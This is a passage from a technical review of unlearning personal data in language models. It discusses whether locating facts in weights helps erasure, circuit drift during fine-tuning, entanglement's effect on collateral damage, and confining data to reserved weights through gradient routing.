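The oracle's advantage for email addresses doesn't prove that location was responsible either, because the oracle used a different loss from the other methods and changed far fewer weights than SimNPO. Lee and colleagues controlled for such differences by training an equally large random set of weights with the same loss, but they didn't try to recover the facts. Boglioni and colleagues did try, but without that control. An experiment that combined the control with recovery attempts could settle whether precise location helps with erasure.

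The design also made the oracle's task easier than real unlearning. The details to keep were in other weights, so the oracle could not overwrite them directly. A real deletion request would usually require a model to forget some people's phone numbers while keeping other people's. The researchers left this case out because some methods did poorly in early tests when the data to forget and the data to keep were of the same type.

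### Precision by weight and precision by layer

*LACUNA* can't show which layers a developer should train. It scatters each group's weights at random over layers 0–13 of the 1B model and 0–29 of the 7B model, so each of these layers holds about the same share of the planted data. The last two blocks and the embeddings hold none.

Fine-tuning all the weights in layers 0–5 of the 1B model by the same amount would change about 6 in 14 of the weights that hold Federica's group, and about 6 in 14 of the other weights in layers 0–13. One of the group's weights is then no more likely to have changed than any other weight, so the precision is about 0.5. Fine-tuning layers 8–13 would give the same result. AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is therefore no evidence against editing layers 4–8. To get a perfect score, a method would have to pick out the right weights within every layer.

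The same limit applies to the experiments with planted facts by Lee and colleagues and Chang and colleagues, who also chose random locations from across the whole model. Ordinary training may not scatter facts so evenly. In Nief and colleagues' models, for example, much of the recall of fine-tuned facts happened in the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. To test layers directly, researchers could plant the same personal details in the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another, then try unlearning them at each depth in both models.

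### Locations that change during training

Researchers usually locate a fact once, before unlearning starts. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location stays the same while the weights change. They looked for circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are small sets of matrices and connections that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They measured each connection's effect on the output, then added up how much these effects had changed after each stage of fine-tuning.

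Circuits changed substantially during training, even for tasks the model could already do well. Their attention components changed much more than their MLP components. For a task that depends on attention, a circuit identified before training can therefore be out of date before training ends, and freezing everything outside it may freeze components the model would have come to use.

Researchers tested whether it helps to train only the matrices located before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic in three ways, training all the matrices, the 800 they had located, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training the located matrices worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training the random ones, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer weights. Results on arithmetic improved when they instead chose matrices using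 the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning, but a developer would have to fine-tune the model once first to find that circuit.

Unlearning facts was a milder case. The researchers compared removing hazardous biology knowledge with removing induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The biology knowledge depends mostly on MLPs, while induction depends mostly on attention. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the material to remove, retention as accuracy on a general science quiz, and MLP movement as the total change in the effects of MLP connections.

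| Task | Part trained | Forgetting | Retention | MLP movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Everything | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.575 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.956 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.739 |
| Induction | Everything | 0.873 | 0.324 | 0.895 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.055 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.113 |

For biology, the located parts beat the random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. For induction, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that locate-then-train methods look effective largely because researchers test them on factual knowledge, where locations change slowly. This is more encouraging for removing personal data than they suggest, since a phone number is also factual knowledge. But the advantage is small, and answering biology questions with four options is a poor proxy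 for recalling a random number.

Slow movement in the MLPs also can't explain the results of Lee and colleagues, who worked only with MLP vectors and still found no benefit from using the true location. If other weights can cancel a fact equally well, even knowing where it is currently stored helps little in suppressing it.

### Facts that share structure with what the model must keep

How hard a fact is to remove may depend less on where it is than on what else uses the same parts of the model. Researchers call this sharing entanglement. To test its effect, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on English Wikipedia with different degrees of entanglement. Each model had 254 million parameters and 16 layers. They then tried to remove the models' knowledge of biology, a subject that made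 up about 3.7 per cent of the text.

Researchers trained models using a method that separates biology from other subjects by steering it into reserved weights, and varied the share of training steps that used the method from 0 to 100 per cent. The larger the share, the further apart the models' final hidden states were for biology articles and other articles, with the biggest jump between 40 and 60 per cent.

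They applied three unlearning methods to every model without using information about how the models had been trained. To compare damage fairly, they measured it when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes each correct token about a third less likely on average. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the loss on retained text rose about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the most separated ones. RMU gave a similar ratio, although it did very little damage to any of the models. The third method pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on retained text. It did only about 1.3 times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the most separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped.

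The researchers acknowledge that their training method may have changed more than entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, because the method also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of each layer. The experiment shows that a model's structure affects the side effects of unlearning, but it can't completely separate the effects of entanglement and location.

Biology is also much easier to separate from a subject like military history than one person's phone number is from another's. Two phone numbers have the same format, are answers to the same kind of question and may pass through the same layers on the way to the output. Knowledge closely related to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, was a harder test in this study too. Two of the three methods still damaged it less in the more separated models, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

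### Confining data to chosen weights during training

If locating a fact afterwards is unreliable, a developer can choose its location before the model learns it. This is the idea behind gradient routing, a 2024 method that controls which weights each training example can change. Wybitul and colleagues used an improved version from 2025, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. SGTM then treats training examples in three ways:

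1. For text labelled as biology, the model makes its predictions normally, but the update changes only the reserved weights.
2. For a random 10 per cent of other text, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the model therefore learns to work without them.
3. For all remaining text, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

In the original SGTM, the developer deletes the reserved weights after training to remove the unwanted knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues left them in place to study unlearning.

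*LACUNA* controls updates in a similar way but has no equivalent of the second step, so its models are never trained to work without the weights that hold personal data. Those weights are also trained on ordinary text. Deleting them could therefore damage the model's general abilities as well as remove the data.

Labelling every relevant text in a huge training set is unrealistic, and a missed document could put a phone number in the ordinary weights. Gradient routing offers some protection because the reserved weights also take up related material that nobody labelled, an effect its developers call absorption. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this happened in their models, because the reserved weights seem to have also taken up biology mentioned in medical and chemistry articles. A person's phone number doesn't belong to a broader topic, however, so absorption may work less well for isolated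 private facts than for a subject like biology.

Individual deletion requests are a further problem. *LACUNA* needed 5 per cent of the weights for each group, which averaged 200 people, so a model has no room for a separate region for each person. Deleting Federica's region would also remove the model's information about the others in her group. A developer could then retrain the region on the others' data, which should take much less compute than retraining the whole model, but neither study tested this.

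A simpler use would be to put all personal data in one region and delete it before releasing the model. Boglioni and colleagues accept that a model may not store a memory in any one place, and similarly suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to particular weights or modules from the start. This would not help with models already trained on such data in the ordinary way.
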